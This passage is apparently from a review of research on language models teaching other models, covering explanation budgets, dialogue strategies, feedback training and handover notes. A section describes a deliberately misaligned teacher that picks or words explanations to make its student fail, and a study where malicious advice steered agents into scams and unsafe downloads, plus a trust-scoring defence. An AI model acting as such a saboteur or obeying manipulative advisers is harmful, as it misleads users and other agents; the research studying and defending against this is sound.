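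However, the rewritten problem kept the structure and style of the original. In a worst-case test, an attacker who had the original problem and 100 queries picked out the matching query 53.8% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing. Deleting names and numbers is weak protection against anyone who already knows a lot about the person. When the student instead invented a new problem of the same type, the attacker succeeded only 5.4% of the time, and the student reached 45.6% of the teacher's score.

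### Which cases to explain

The teachers in Google's protocol have no information about their student. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave the teacher some information about the student and limited how much it could explain.

The student normally writes out its reasoning and then answers. When the teacher intervenes, its explanation replaces the student's reasoning, and the student only adds the answer. The budget is the share of questions on which the teacher may intervene. Most of the experiments used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts to answer, such as whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The others used multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA) and math problems (GSM8K). On GSM8K, the teacher gave only the first step to avoid revealing the answer. The models came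 from the Flan-T5 and LLaMA families and are very weak by current standards.

With an unlimited budget, the student's accuracy changed as follows (in percent). The last column uses explanations written by people.

| Task | Student | Teacher | Own reasoning | Teacher's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
| StrategyQA | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 |
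| CommonsenseQA | Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 |

A weak teacher did harm. LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6% to 69.1% on StrategyQA when it had to use LLaMA-7B's explanations.

To spend a limited budget well, the teacher estimates how much each explanation would help. It sees a few questions that the student answered using its own reasoning, and a few that it answered using the teacher's. For each new question, the teacher then imitates the student twice, once in each situation, and notes how much probability the imitation gives to the correct answer. The expected utility of explaining is the difference:

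$$\hat{U} = \hat{c}_{\text{with}} - \hat{c}_{\text{without}}.$$

The teacher explains the questions with the highest $\hat{U}$ until the budget runs out. The next table shows the accuracy of Flan-T5-Large on StrategyQA for different budgets and ways of choosing questions. Without the teacher's explanations, the model scored 58.5%.

| Questions the teacher explains | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
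|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Highest estimated benefit | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Highest actual benefit | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |
| Lowest estimated benefit | 53.0 | 51.1 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 62.5 |

Explaining 40% of the questions worked much better than explaining all of them, because the teacher was often wrong and its explanations changed some of the student's correct answers to incorrect ones. The row for actual benefit, which requires the student to report its real confidence, shows how much a better picture of the student would help.

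These figures overstate the teacher's ability because it used the correct answers to compute $\hat{U}$. It could hold back an explanation that pointed to the wrong answer, which a real teacher often can't do. When the teacher had to treat its own answers as correct, the student scored 62.3% at a 20% budget, compared with 60.4% for random choice. The stronger pair lost less from this change. LLaMA-7B scored 66.2% when LLaMA-65B chose using its own answers, and 62.3% with random choice.

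So far the teacher has been helping with the same question the student is answering. To test whether explanations also help with new questions, Saha and colleagues had LLaMA-65B explain ten questions, then put the questions, answers and explanations into LLaMA-7B's context and tested it on others. LLaMA-7B scored 61.6%, compared with 57.9% when given the questions and answers without explanations and 53.9% when given explanations it had written itself. The comparison with unexplained examples matters most, because it suggests that the teacher's explanations added nearly four points.

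### Fitting the explanation to the student

Saha and colleagues also tried to tailor the explanations to the student. They showed the teacher a few human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones, each next to the student's failed reasoning. The tailored explanations tended to be shorter and more direct. One question was whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The student answered no when the teacher's ordinary explanation said that she is an actress and that the university is a private Ivy League school, but yes when the tailored explanation said that she had attended Princeton. On average the effect was small. At a 20% budget, LLaMA-7B scored 69.0% with tailored explanations and 66.5% with ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

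Research on human students gives some support for short explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), brief explanations by experts helped the people who started out stronger. Wordier ones from a language model gave no advantage over learning alone, although a language model had rated them highly. The paper calls these subgroup results exploratory.

Newer models are better at working out what a student lacks, at least in a simple setting. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, gave models a network of points with rewards. A learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it can find. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection. An ideal teacher picks the connection $x$ with the highest value of

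$$U(x) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid \text{route})\,\bigl[V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\bigr],$$

where $K$ is a set of connections the learner might know and $V$ is the best total reward it could collect with that knowledge. Like $\hat{U}$, this is the result with teaching minus the result without it, but averaged over everything the learner might already know.

This formula predicted the choices of most of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, better than simpler rules such as pointing to the largest rewards. Human teachers did better after an exercise in which they first marked three connections that the learner probably didn't know. The models did the exercise correctly but didn't reliably teach better afterwards. Because the learner was a simple planning program, the result shows that models can choose what to teach, but not that they can word it so that another language model understands.

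A teacher can also learn from its students' mistakes. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?* (2024), a teacher analysed its students' errors and then rewrote its examples. The paper reports the teacher's own scores, which rose by less than one point between the first and fifth rounds on a test of recognising logical fallacies.

### A teacher with bad aims

The last row of the budget table comes from a test of a misaligned teacher, one meant to make the student fail. Saha and colleagues had it explain the questions with the lowest $\hat{U}$, which the student would probably answer correctly on its own but incorrectly with the explanation. This reduced accuracy from 58.5% to about 51%, close to guessing on yes/no questions. The teacher wrote its explanations in the usual way, so the harm came from the choice of which questions to explain. When it had to explain every question,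 the student scored 62.5%.

Deceptive wording did much less damage. In a second test, the researchers altered human explanations to support the wrong answer ("Strawberries grow high up on the tree") and gave them to the teacher as examples to follow. At a 60% budget, the student scored 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with an honest teacher. That was still ten points better than the student did alone, partly because the deceptive teacher chose the questions where it expected to help most. The test therefore shows little about what a teacher could do with both harmful choices and harmful wording.

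In these tests, the teacher's text replaced the student's own reasoning, so the student couldn't reject it. A more recent study, *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that could ignore advice but mostly followed it. The agents ran on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, pick the best offer among listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, had the right solution and sent the agent a suggestion at each step.

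Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. There were only 24 tasks, but the drop appeared in every model. The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked, but they seem not to have used this judgement when solving the tasks. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the malicious adviser's recommendations at −0.47 on average, and the helpful adviser's at 0.54.

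### Combining a message with experience

An agent that can try things out has another way to check what it is told. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built a computational model of a student that learns a video game from both a written message and its own play. The games look like coloured squares on a grid, and the player has to discover which colours are deadly, which it can push, and how to win.

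The student considers many possible sets of rules. Each set, called a theory $T$, is a short program that it can run as a game in its head. Given its experience $E$ and a message $L$, it judges a theory by Bayes' rule:

$$P(T \mid E, L) \propto P(E \mid T)\, P(L \mid T)\, P(T).$$

$P(T)$ is the theory's probability before any evidence, which is higher for simpler rules. To estimate $P(E \mid T)$, the student replays its own moves under the theory 20 times and counts how often the same events occur. $P(L \mid T)$ is the probability that someone who believed $T$ would write this message. The student estimates it by giving a description of $T$ to a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, and reading off the probability of the message. For example, someone who thinks that yellow kills is much more likely to write "Avoid yellow at all cost" than someone who doesn't.

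There are far too many theories to check them all, so the student keeps 20 at a time. It repeatedly changes one rule in each and tends to keep the changes that fit the evidence better. It also uses the message to decide which changes to try. When choosing a move, the student looks for ones that bring it closer to winning and ones for which its theories predict different outcomes.

To teach, the system runs the same machinery the other way. It takes its most probable theory $T_{\text{best}}$ and samples advice from the language model,

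$$L_{\text{new}} \sim P_{\text{LM}}(\,\cdot \mid T_{\text{best}}).$$

The message therefore gives the theory the teacher currently rates most likely, but omits the teacher's confidence in it and the other theories the teacher still rates as possible.

Colas and colleagues tested this on ten games with 120 people and with simulated players. One group learned from play alone, another also read a message from an earlier human player, and a third also read a message from the computer model. Each person played five games and had 15 lives to complete the four levels of each. Performance is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a player solves more levels with fewer lives. The table shows the gain over play alone.

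| Learner | Message from a person | Message from the model |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Computer model | +0.04 | +0.09 |

Warnings were especially useful. In four of the games, players who had read a warning died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped people least in games that depend on fast reactions, where a message can convey little.

The language model learned more from advice written by other copies of itself than from advice written by people, and the wording seems to be the reason. Even when a copy based its advice on a person's play, other copies learned more from it than from advice people had written themselves. People used analogies ("orange is like terminator") and general tips, which other people could use but the model mostly couldn't.

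These gains came from a Bayesian program that uses a language model to interpret and write messages. Colas and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3.1-70B as an ordinary agent, with notes and step-by-step reasoning. It never solved more than one level of any game, and the advice made no significant difference. The model dates from 2024, so a current one might do much better. But the experiment is poor evidence that a language-model student weighs messages as the formula describes.

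### When the message is wrong

The formula shows how a student should discount a message that its own trials contradict. Suppose the student is deciding between "green kills" and "green is harmless" and considers them equally likely. It then receives a message to avoid green, which a writer who believes that green kills is 20 times more likely to send than one who believes it is harmless. The odds are now 20 to 1 that green kills.

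Then the student touches green by accident and survives. If survival is 50 times more likely when green is harmless, the odds that green kills become 20 to 50, and the probability falls from 95% to 29%. After a second safe touch it is below 1%. The numbers are invented, but the model uses this arithmetic. The evidence outweighs the message without the student having to decide that the teacher was lying or mistaken.

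A student who tries something falsely described as useful soon discovers the error, but one who believes a false warning is discouraged from the trial that would refute it. In one game, a human player and the computer model both read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. About 11% of the human messages contained an error, and the instructions had told people that this was possible.

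The model also gives too much weight to its teacher's messages. $P(L \mid T)$ is the probability that a writer who knows the true rules would write the message, so the formula does not account for a writer who is wrong about them. Colas and colleagues say that a better model would have to estimate how reliable advice is.

Language models may have the opposite weakness once results come in. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models received background information and then a stream of experimental data. They changed their stated beliefs more than the data justified and gave too little weight to what they already knew. A student model that did this would quickly drop a false warning, but it might also drop a true one if it escaped harm by luck.

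Robinson and colleagues built a harness that does estimate reliability, although it doesn't use the results of the agent's actions. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second, which doesn't see the advice itself, rates that action with a value $v$ between −1 and 1. A third chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The harness keeps a trust score $\lambda$, which starts at 0.5, and treats $(1+v)/2$ as the likelihood that the adviser means well. It computes the Bayesian posterior $p$ from this and moves part of the way towards it:

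$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + 0.5\,|v|\,(p - \lambda).$$

If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\tau$, an estimate of how often the agent is right on its own.

Under malicious advice, the harness raised the success rate by 36 points, which makes up for most of the damage. A simple warning in the prompt that advice might be manipulative raised it by 18. But the harness also lowered the success rate by 17 points when the advice was good, because with $\tau = 0.7$, a first piece of advice can change the agent's mind only if $v$ is above about 0.89, and the average rating for good advice was 0.54.

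## Teaching through questions and answers

In a dialogue, the student can ask about anything the teacher left out, and the teacher can find out what the student has misunderstood. Suppose the student in the shop example gets a return request 20 days after delivery. It can ask the teacher, "Does it matter how long the customer has had the item?" and learn something that it couldn't learn from ten more logs of recent purchases. But the student will only ask if it suspects that the delay matters. Otherwise the teacher has to check the student's understanding, for example by asking what it would do with a return after three weeks.

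In a dialogue, the two agents write the transmitted text together. Let $k$ be the knowledge that only the teacher has, and $c_t$ the conversation after $t$ rounds. In the next round, the student writes a message $u_t$ and the teacher replies with $w_t$:

$$u_t \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad w_t \sim \pi_T(\cdot \mid c_t, u_t, k), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t, u_t, w_t).$$

After $N$ rounds, the student does its task with $c_N$ in its context instead of $m$. A dialogue can therefore help only by giving the student better text than the teacher would have written unasked. Testing this requires comparing the dialogue with a good written lesson, because almost any teaching would beat no help at all.

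### Questions about a document

In *INTERACT*, Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons. They collected 1,347 items for a student to learn about: 467 song lyrics, 346 news articles, 214 film plots, 170 excerpts from academic papers and 150 images. They chose texts from after December 2023 so that the models wouldn't know them from pretraining. For each item, GPT-4o wrote a lesson and a nine-question quiz. The researchers threw out quiz questions that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, could answer without the text.

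The student took the quiz after reading the lesson, after questioning a teacher that had the original text, or after both. The questioning lasted five rounds, with a quiz after each. In one example, the text was a news article about an eclipse on Mars caused by its moon Phobos. The student asked why anyone should care what happens to Phobos. The teacher replied that its orbit is shrinking and that in about 50 million years the moon will hit Mars or break up into a ring. The student could then answer a quiz question about the moon's fate.

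The table gives the average quiz scores, in percent, for the four kinds of text. The last column gives the score of a teacher that has access to the text.

| Student | No help | Five questions | Lesson | Lesson and five questions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.1 | 60.1 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| LLaMA-70B | 60.3 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 91.2 |
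| Ministral-8B | 33.8 | 59.7 | 67.7 | 69.4 | 82.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 46.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma-9B | 47.2 | 63.7 | 75.4 | 77.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-27B | 52.8 | 65.2 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 89.8 |

Five questions raised the scores by 12 to 26 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to a 25% improvement". But all seven students scored higher with only the lesson than with only the questions, so these averages don't support the abstract's claim that students without a lesson can catch up in as few as five rounds. For students that already had the lesson, asking questions added only two or three points.

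Kendapadi and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini "recovered" 81% of the teacher's score by asking questions, but this includes the 48% it scored before asking any. Asking questions closed 61% of the gap between its initial score and the teacher's, and the lesson closed 73%. The initial 48% is surprisingly high, given that the researchers had used the same model to filter out easy test questions. On news articles, the untaught student got 72% right. Kendapadi and colleagues think it was using knowledge of earlier events from pretraining, so some of the later gain may also have come from reminding it of what it already knew.

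The lesson probably worked better than asking questions because its writer could see the whole text and pick out what mattered, while the student had to ask about a text it had never seen. One student, whose text was the lyrics of a Kylie Minogue song, asked what had inspired her to create the song, which lyrics are unlikely to reveal. The comparison was slightly unfair to dialogue because GPT-4o wrote the lessons and weaker models answered the questions. But LLaMA-8B scored about 65% with a lesson that LLaMA-8B had written, above the 60% it reached by asking questions.

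The best evidence for dialogue comes from students that started with a poor lesson. LLaMA-8B scored 65.4% with a lesson written by LLaMA-8B and 70.9% with one written by GPT-4o. Five questions closed the gap, bringing the scores to 71.7% and 71.6%. The gain was largest for film plots, where the score rose from 51% to 61%.

A weak teacher also did little harm. LLaMA-8B learned no more from LLaMA-70B than from a copy of itself, and LLaMA-70B did about as well when LLaMA-8B taught it as when a copy of itself did. Kendapadi and colleagues conclude that students fail to use a stronger teacher's knowledge. A simpler explanation is that both teachers had the same text and only needed to look up the answers. The students had also already read a lesson, so even an excellent teacher had little to add.

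In another experiment, the student read a transcript of another model's dialogue. LLaMA-8B averaged 61.5% with a transcript of LLaMA-70B questioning its teacher and 60.6% with one from its own dialogue, so it did just as well by only reading as by asking. The formula predicts this, because the student keeps nothing from a dialogue except the text. Kendapadi and colleagues instead take the result to mean that passive reading "cannot substitute for pro-active engagement", since LLaMA-70B's better transcript didn't help much.

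It is hard to predict which dialogues will teach well. Kendapadi and colleagues computed 53 features of each dialogue, such as the complexity of the language and the overlap between the student's questions and the quiz, and used them to train a program to predict the student's gain. For most kinds of text, the predictions were nearly useless. They were slightly better for song lyrics, where one of the most useful features was the number of different words the student had seen.

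### Ten alien species

Dialogue can take many forms besides a student asking and a teacher answering. *Teaching LLMs Naturally* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them, with GPT-4o as both teacher and student. The lesson consisted of 50 facts from a made-up taxonomy of ten alien species, covering each one's diet, habitat, body shape, way of moving and social structure. The teacher had all the facts in its prompt, and the student started with none of them.

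The teacher and student exchanged 40 messages, 20 each, and after each of the teacher's messages the student summarized what it had understood in a sentence or two. The student then had to write out the whole taxonomy. A fact counted as correct only if the species, the feature and the value all matched the original. The table gives the average number of correct facts in the first phase of the experiment.

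| Strategy | What happens | Facts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | The teacher explains the categories, then sorts the species into them | 49.4 |
| Bottom-up | The teacher describes single species and the student looks for patterns | 0.2 |
| Learner questions | The student asks and the teacher only answers | 22.6 |
| Teacher questions | The teacher asks questions to make the student reason | 16.2 |
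| Mixed learner questions | The teacher explains a part, then invites questions about it | 50.0 |
| Mixed teacher questions | The teacher explains a part, asks a question to check, and gives feedback | 29.4 |
| Top-down with learner questions | Top-down, with a pause for questions after each part | 40.0 |
| Top-down with teacher questions | Top-down, with questions to check understanding | 25.4 |
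| Bottom-up with learner questions | Bottom-up, with pauses for questions | 40.0 |
| Bottom-up with teacher questions | Bottom-up, with short questions that help the student generalise | 42.0 |

A top-down lesson might begin, "There are two main types of locomotion: ground-based and air-based". A bottom-up lesson might begin with a species called Zorblax, which lives in acid bogs and has gelatinous skin, and then move on to similar species.

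The material explains some of the low scores. Teaching by questions works when the student can reason its way to the answer, as in a maths problem, but the student can't work out what an invented animal eats. If the teacher asks which way of moving would suit a crystal desert, the student can only guess, and the question takes up a message that could have stated a fact. Questions from the student have a similar problem, because 20 questions can't cover 50 facts unless the student asks about several at once.

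Patania and colleagues also had GPT-4o count how many facts came up in each dialogue. Across the ten strategies, this count correlated strongly with the number of facts the student rebuilt ($r = 0.89$). The strategies therefore seem to have differed mainly in how much of the taxonomy the dialogues covered. This is useful for choosing a strategy when a dialogue is limited to 40 messages, but it gives no reason to think that the student learns a fact better by asking for it.

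### Dialogue against plain text

Patania and colleagues argue that the social exchange itself helps. As a control, they gave a student the taxonomy as a short glossary-like text, with no dialogue. They report that the teaching strategies outperformed this control.

The last column in the results chart, labelled "expert_with_text", appears to be the control, although no column is called "glossary". It shows 19.0 correct facts. If it is the control, eight of the ten strategies beat plain text, while teacher questions (16.2) and bottom-up teaching (0.2) did worse.

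The score of 19.0 may also understate what the glossary taught. The student named all ten species but matched only two of the five features, and for those two it got 19 of 20 facts right. It also produced 17 of the taxonomy's 26 different values, more than two features would account for. One guess is that the student remembered facts about the other features but listed those features under different names ("society" for "social structure", say), so the scoring rejected every fact under them.

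The "expert" column further weakens the case for dialogue. The expert is a copy of GPT-4o with the taxonomy in its prompt as structured data, and it rebuilt all 50 facts without talking to a teacher. Top-down teaching was also almost entirely one-way, since the student contributed only summaries, yet it scored 49.4 against 50.0 for the best strategy with questions. Complete, well-organised text was therefore enough, and the experiment is better evidence for that than for any benefit of conversation itself.

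### One dialogue is not enough

In the first phase, Patania and colleagues ran each dialogue once and had the student rebuild the taxonomy from it five times. The repetitions show how consistently the student could interpret a given dialogue, but not whether a second dialogue would have gone the same way.

They then tested four of the strategies on three different taxonomies. The table gives the average number of correct facts and the standard deviation.

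| Strategy | Facts out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Top-down | 46.5 ± 5.6 |
| Mixed learner questions | 39.9 ± 16.7 |
| Learner questions | 25.2 ± 5.8 |
| Bottom-up | 20.9 ± 25.8 |

These figures fit three runs per strategy, one for each taxonomy. If so, since no run can score above 50, mixed learner questions must have produced two nearly perfect results and one of about 21. Bottom-up teaching must have produced one result near 50, one of about 12 and one near zero. The 0.2 in the first phase was therefore an unlucky run of a very erratic method. Most strategies in the middle of the first table had no second run, so that part of the table deserves little trust.

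Patania and colleagues suspect that mixed learner questions sometimes fail because the teacher moves on without checking what the student has understood, so they suggest adding short tests. This is plausible, but their results don't support it yet. In the first phase, checking the student with questions did much worse than pausing for the student's questions in two of three comparisons (29.4 against 50.0, and 25.4 against 40.0) and slightly better in the third. But these were also single runs, and a test at the end might work better than one after every part.

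Testing also demands more of the teacher. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), which is about tutoring people, reports that leading models do badly over a long session. The tutor has to plan the order of topics, ask good questions and work out from the answers what the student knows, all at once. The paper's system leaves the planning to a small separate program, which uses a map of which topics depend on which to choose the next topic and decide how long to spend on it. With this system, more students reached full mastery, and in fewer turns, than with a stronger model as the tutor.

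### Recalling facts and using them

A student that can recite a taxonomy may still be unable to use it. Patania and colleagues tested this with the game 20 Questions. The student sees the names of eight species, one of them the secret target, and asks yes/no questions about features until it can name the target. A student that knows the taxonomy can choose questions that each rule out about half of the remaining species.

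Across the ten strategies, the number of facts a student could rebuild was almost uncorrelated with the number of questions it needed ($r = -0.044$). The student taught by teacher questions had rebuilt only 16 facts but did not play significantly worse than the expert, while the student taught bottom-up with teacher questions had rebuilt 42 and did play significantly worse. Patania and colleagues compare this to the difference between "knowing that" and "knowing how".

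The gap may be real, but the game measures it poorly. With eight candidates, three perfect questions are enough, and the expert needed a median of five. Someone who knew only the names and asked "Is it this one?" about each in turn would need 4.4 on average, so knowledge can lower the count only slightly. Counting questions also makes a student that guesses early and wrongly look efficient. And a correlation across ten strategies, with one dialogue each, could easily miss a moderate relationship.

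An earlier paper by the same group found different results, which is another reason for caution. In *Dialogic Social Learning for Artificial Agents* (2025), students played the same game, and dialogue had a clear advantage over one-way teaching. The best results came from strategies in which the student led with questions. In the 2026 paper, a student given a one-way top-down explanation did not play significantly worse than the expert, while three of the six mixed strategies led to significantly worse play. Learner questions alone were also among the weakest strategies for rebuilding the taxonomy. The 2026 dialogues were longer, with 20 messages from each agent instead of 10, which may explain the difference. It may also be due to chance, because both papers rest on one dialogue per strategy.

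The most efficient student in the 2025 paper had learned from a top-down explanation combined with its own questions. Its median number of questions per game was slightly lower than the expert's, even though the expert was given every fact. Either teaching somehow prepares a model to use facts better than a list does, or the results vary a lot by chance. More dialogues per strategy would show which explanation is right.

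### A recipe that fails on another machine

In both sets of experiments, the teacher knew what the student would need, because the quiz covered the document and the test covered the taxonomy. This gave written lessons an advantage they often lack in practice. A teacher that doesn't know the student's situation can't write a complete lesson, however much it knows about the subject.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with email, a chat channel and freedom to install software. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Doug had learned, with some human help, how to download research papers, and the researchers told it to teach Mira.

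The lesson went as follows:

1. Doug sent a command for downloading a paper, along with other tips.
2. Mira tried the tips and found that its machine had no web browser. It ran the download command and got a file of only 1.9 kilobytes, which it considered suspicious. The file turned out to be a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out automated visitors.
3. Mira tried the paper's summary page, met another CAPTCHA, listed what had failed and asked how Doug dealt with it.
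4. Doug answered that it had downloaded the same paper that day without trouble, perhaps by luck. It suggested asking a human for the file, trying a different address on the same site, or using a browser. It also explained how it had set up its own browser.
5. Mira tried the other address, and the download worked.

In its first message, Doug assumed that Mira's machine was like its own. Doug could not know which assumptions would fail until Mira tried the command, and a longer explanation might well have left out the detail Mira needed. Doug learned what to explain next when Mira reported what had failed. Neither the quiz nor the alien taxonomy required this kind of exchange, which may be why dialogue had so little advantage there.

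This case shows that two agents on real, differently configured machines can find a fault in a recipe and fix it without a person dictating each step. It doesn't show how often this works, and Shapira and colleagues present it only as a documented instance. It is also unclear whether Mira needed a teacher. Doug's main advantage was a record of what had worked, but the two agents had the same weights, so Mira might have thought of the other address itself. Nobody ran a copy of Mira without Doug to find out.

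Shapira and colleagues go further and describe an "active alignment of internal states" between the agents, but the messages and command results in the log are enough to explain the outcome. The researchers also started the lesson themselves, so the case is not evidence that an agent will offer to teach or ask for help unprompted.

### When the teacher corrects an attempt

Mira got its feedback from the machine, but a teacher can also supply feedback by looking at the student's attempt and pointing out the mistake. Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Socratic Students*, using school maths and programming problems. The students were two small models, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, and the teacher was the much larger Qwen-72B. The researchers kept only problems that the teacher could solve and the student mostly couldn't. The student could ask five questions, and the teacher had instructions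 to help without giving the final answer.

After each reply, the student made five attempts at the problem. The score, called pass@5, is the probability that at least one of them is right. By the end of the dialogue, the score on maths had risen by 0.85 for Qwen-7B and 0.78 for Mistral-7B. On programming, the gains were 0.47 and 0.65, respectively.

These gains are large, but they are measured against no help, on problems chosen because the student had failed them. A teacher that is barred from stating the final answer can still explain every step before it. The experiment has no comparison student that gets the same help in a written hint, so it can't show how much the questions contributed.

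In one version of the dialogue, the student first wrote a full solution and the teacher marked it before any questions. On maths, Qwen-7B immediately scored 21.5 points higher with this marking than without it, though the lead shrank as the dialogue went on. On programming, marking worked better after a couple of questions than at the start. Ambati and colleagues think a wrong start on a program can mislead the student for several turns, so a later correction catches more of the accumulated errors.

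The researchers also trained students to ask better questions. At each turn, the student proposed several questions, the teacher answered each one, and the researchers measured how well the student did with each answer. They then trained the student to prefer the questions that had helped most. On maths, this raised Qwen-7B's score by an average of 7 points across the turns, and the trained student needed three fewer turns to reach the untrained student's final score. The trained student's first questions resembled those the untrained student asked only later.

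Even a precise correction helps only if the student uses it. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models hard problems in maths, programming and logic. After each wrong answer, a teacher that knew the solution explained the mistake. The models solved more problems with each round of feedback but left many unsolved. The teacher gave away the solution in only about 0.3% of cases, so leaked answers can't account for much of the improvement.

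In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work out how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances. The teacher pointed out which assumption was wrong. The model considered the objection, wrote "I think I should stick with my answer", and repeated its answer. The teacher then named the term that didn't cancel, and the model gave the same answer a third time without reasoning about it.

A model could be too willing to follow suggestions and still be bad at learning from criticism. The agents that followed a malicious adviser in the experiment by Robinson and colleagues received a ready-made next action, which is easy to adopt. To use a correction, the student has to find its own error and redo the work.

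### Training a model to learn from dialogue

Developers can train a model to use a teacher better. Psychologists use the term social meta-learning for the way children learn how to learn from other people. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, turned this idea into a training method for language models:

1. The student gets a maths problem. The teacher, which can be an untrained copy of the same model, gets the problem and the correct answer.
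2. The student attempts the problem. If it is wrong, the teacher comments and the student tries again, for up to four turns.
3. The student has eight such dialogues about each problem. A dialogue earns a reward $r$ if the student reaches the right answer, and a later success counts for less.
4. The training program compares each dialogue $k$ with the other seven,

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

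and changes the student's weights to make its messages more likely where $A_k$ is positive and less likely where it is negative.

This fine-tuning prepares the student for run-time teaching. The student is rewarded for solving the problem, but it starts many of the dialogues with a wrong answer and can then earn the reward only by using the teacher's comments. Training should give it a habit of using comments, which it can apply to lessons it later receives as text.

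Cook and colleagues checked whether the student was just getting better at maths by training another copy of the model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, on the same problems without a teacher. The two copies did about equally well on their first attempt at new problems, but the one trained with a teacher pulled ahead as the conversation continued. It kept improving for ten turns, although it had trained on only four. It also made better use of feedback on programming problems, which it hadn't practised, so maths knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

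The training also helped when the student received a problem piece by piece, the way people often explain things in a chat. The table gives the percentage of maths problems the model solved.

| Training | Whole problem at once | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Practice without a teacher | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Practice with a teacher | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Practice with a teacher added 7 points in the second case, but the model still scored 24 points lower than when it saw the whole problem, partly because models answer before they have all the facts.

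Training on dialogues did little by itself to make the student ask for missing facts, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier stage called Q-priming. They took dialogues in which the student had given a wrong answer and sometimes replaced that answer with a useful question. A copy of the student wrote the question with access to the teacher's solution, so it could identify what was worth asking. The probability of a replacement was $0.75^t$ at turn $t$, so most questions came near the start. After training on these dialogues and then on the usual ones, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification when a problem was given in pieces, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

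Cook and colleagues also found that an untrained student solved more problems when its teacher was a stronger model, unlike the students in *INTERACT*. The two results are compatible because any competent reader can look up an answer in a news article, but finding the flaw in someone else's reasoning takes some mathematical ability, even with the correct answer at hand. A stronger teacher made little difference in training, however. The student could learn to use comments even when its teacher was a copy of itself.

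Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with a similar method, again using only maths problems. Its average score with a teacher's feedback on three kinds of problem outside maths rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while practice without a teacher left it at 31.9%. The largest gain was on language puzzles, from 42% to 56%. Without a teacher, the trained model also did better on seven of ten interactive tasks, such as finding the way through a maze, but its score on one code-editing test fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

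In a further version, the model also learned to predict what the teacher would say, without seeing the teacher's solution. It could then criticise its own attempts, and surprisingly, it did better with its own criticism than with a teacher that knew the answer. Such a student can partly replace the teacher, at least for problems where it can recognise a mistake by checking its own reasoning. It still couldn't learn facts it hasn't been given this way, such as a shop's refund deadline.

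A student that changes its answer more readily when a teacher objects may also do so when the teacher is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues leave open whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people regardless of the facts. The teachers in their training had access to correct solutions or test results, so the student had little reason to learn when to reject an objection.

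## Handover notes, transcripts and skill files

If Doug had left Mira only a written recipe for downloading papers, Mira would have had to find the fault in it alone. A teacher that won't be there to answer questions has to guess who will read its text and for what task. Write $g$ for that guess, a probability distribution over students $S$ and tasks $q$, and $J_q(\pi)$ for a policy's average score on task $q$. The best text to leave is then

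$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_{(S,q) \sim g}\bigl[J_q(\pi_S^m)\bigr].$$

A text that is the best possible under $g$ can still fail if the actual student is weaker than the imagined one or has a different job. The writer can avoid choosing what to include by leaving its whole log, but then the student has to find what matters.

### Taking over unfinished work

The guess is easiest when the reader will continue the writer's own task. KC and Budathoki (2026) tested this case in *Handoff Debt* with 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started each task, and the experimenters interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 unfinished jobs.

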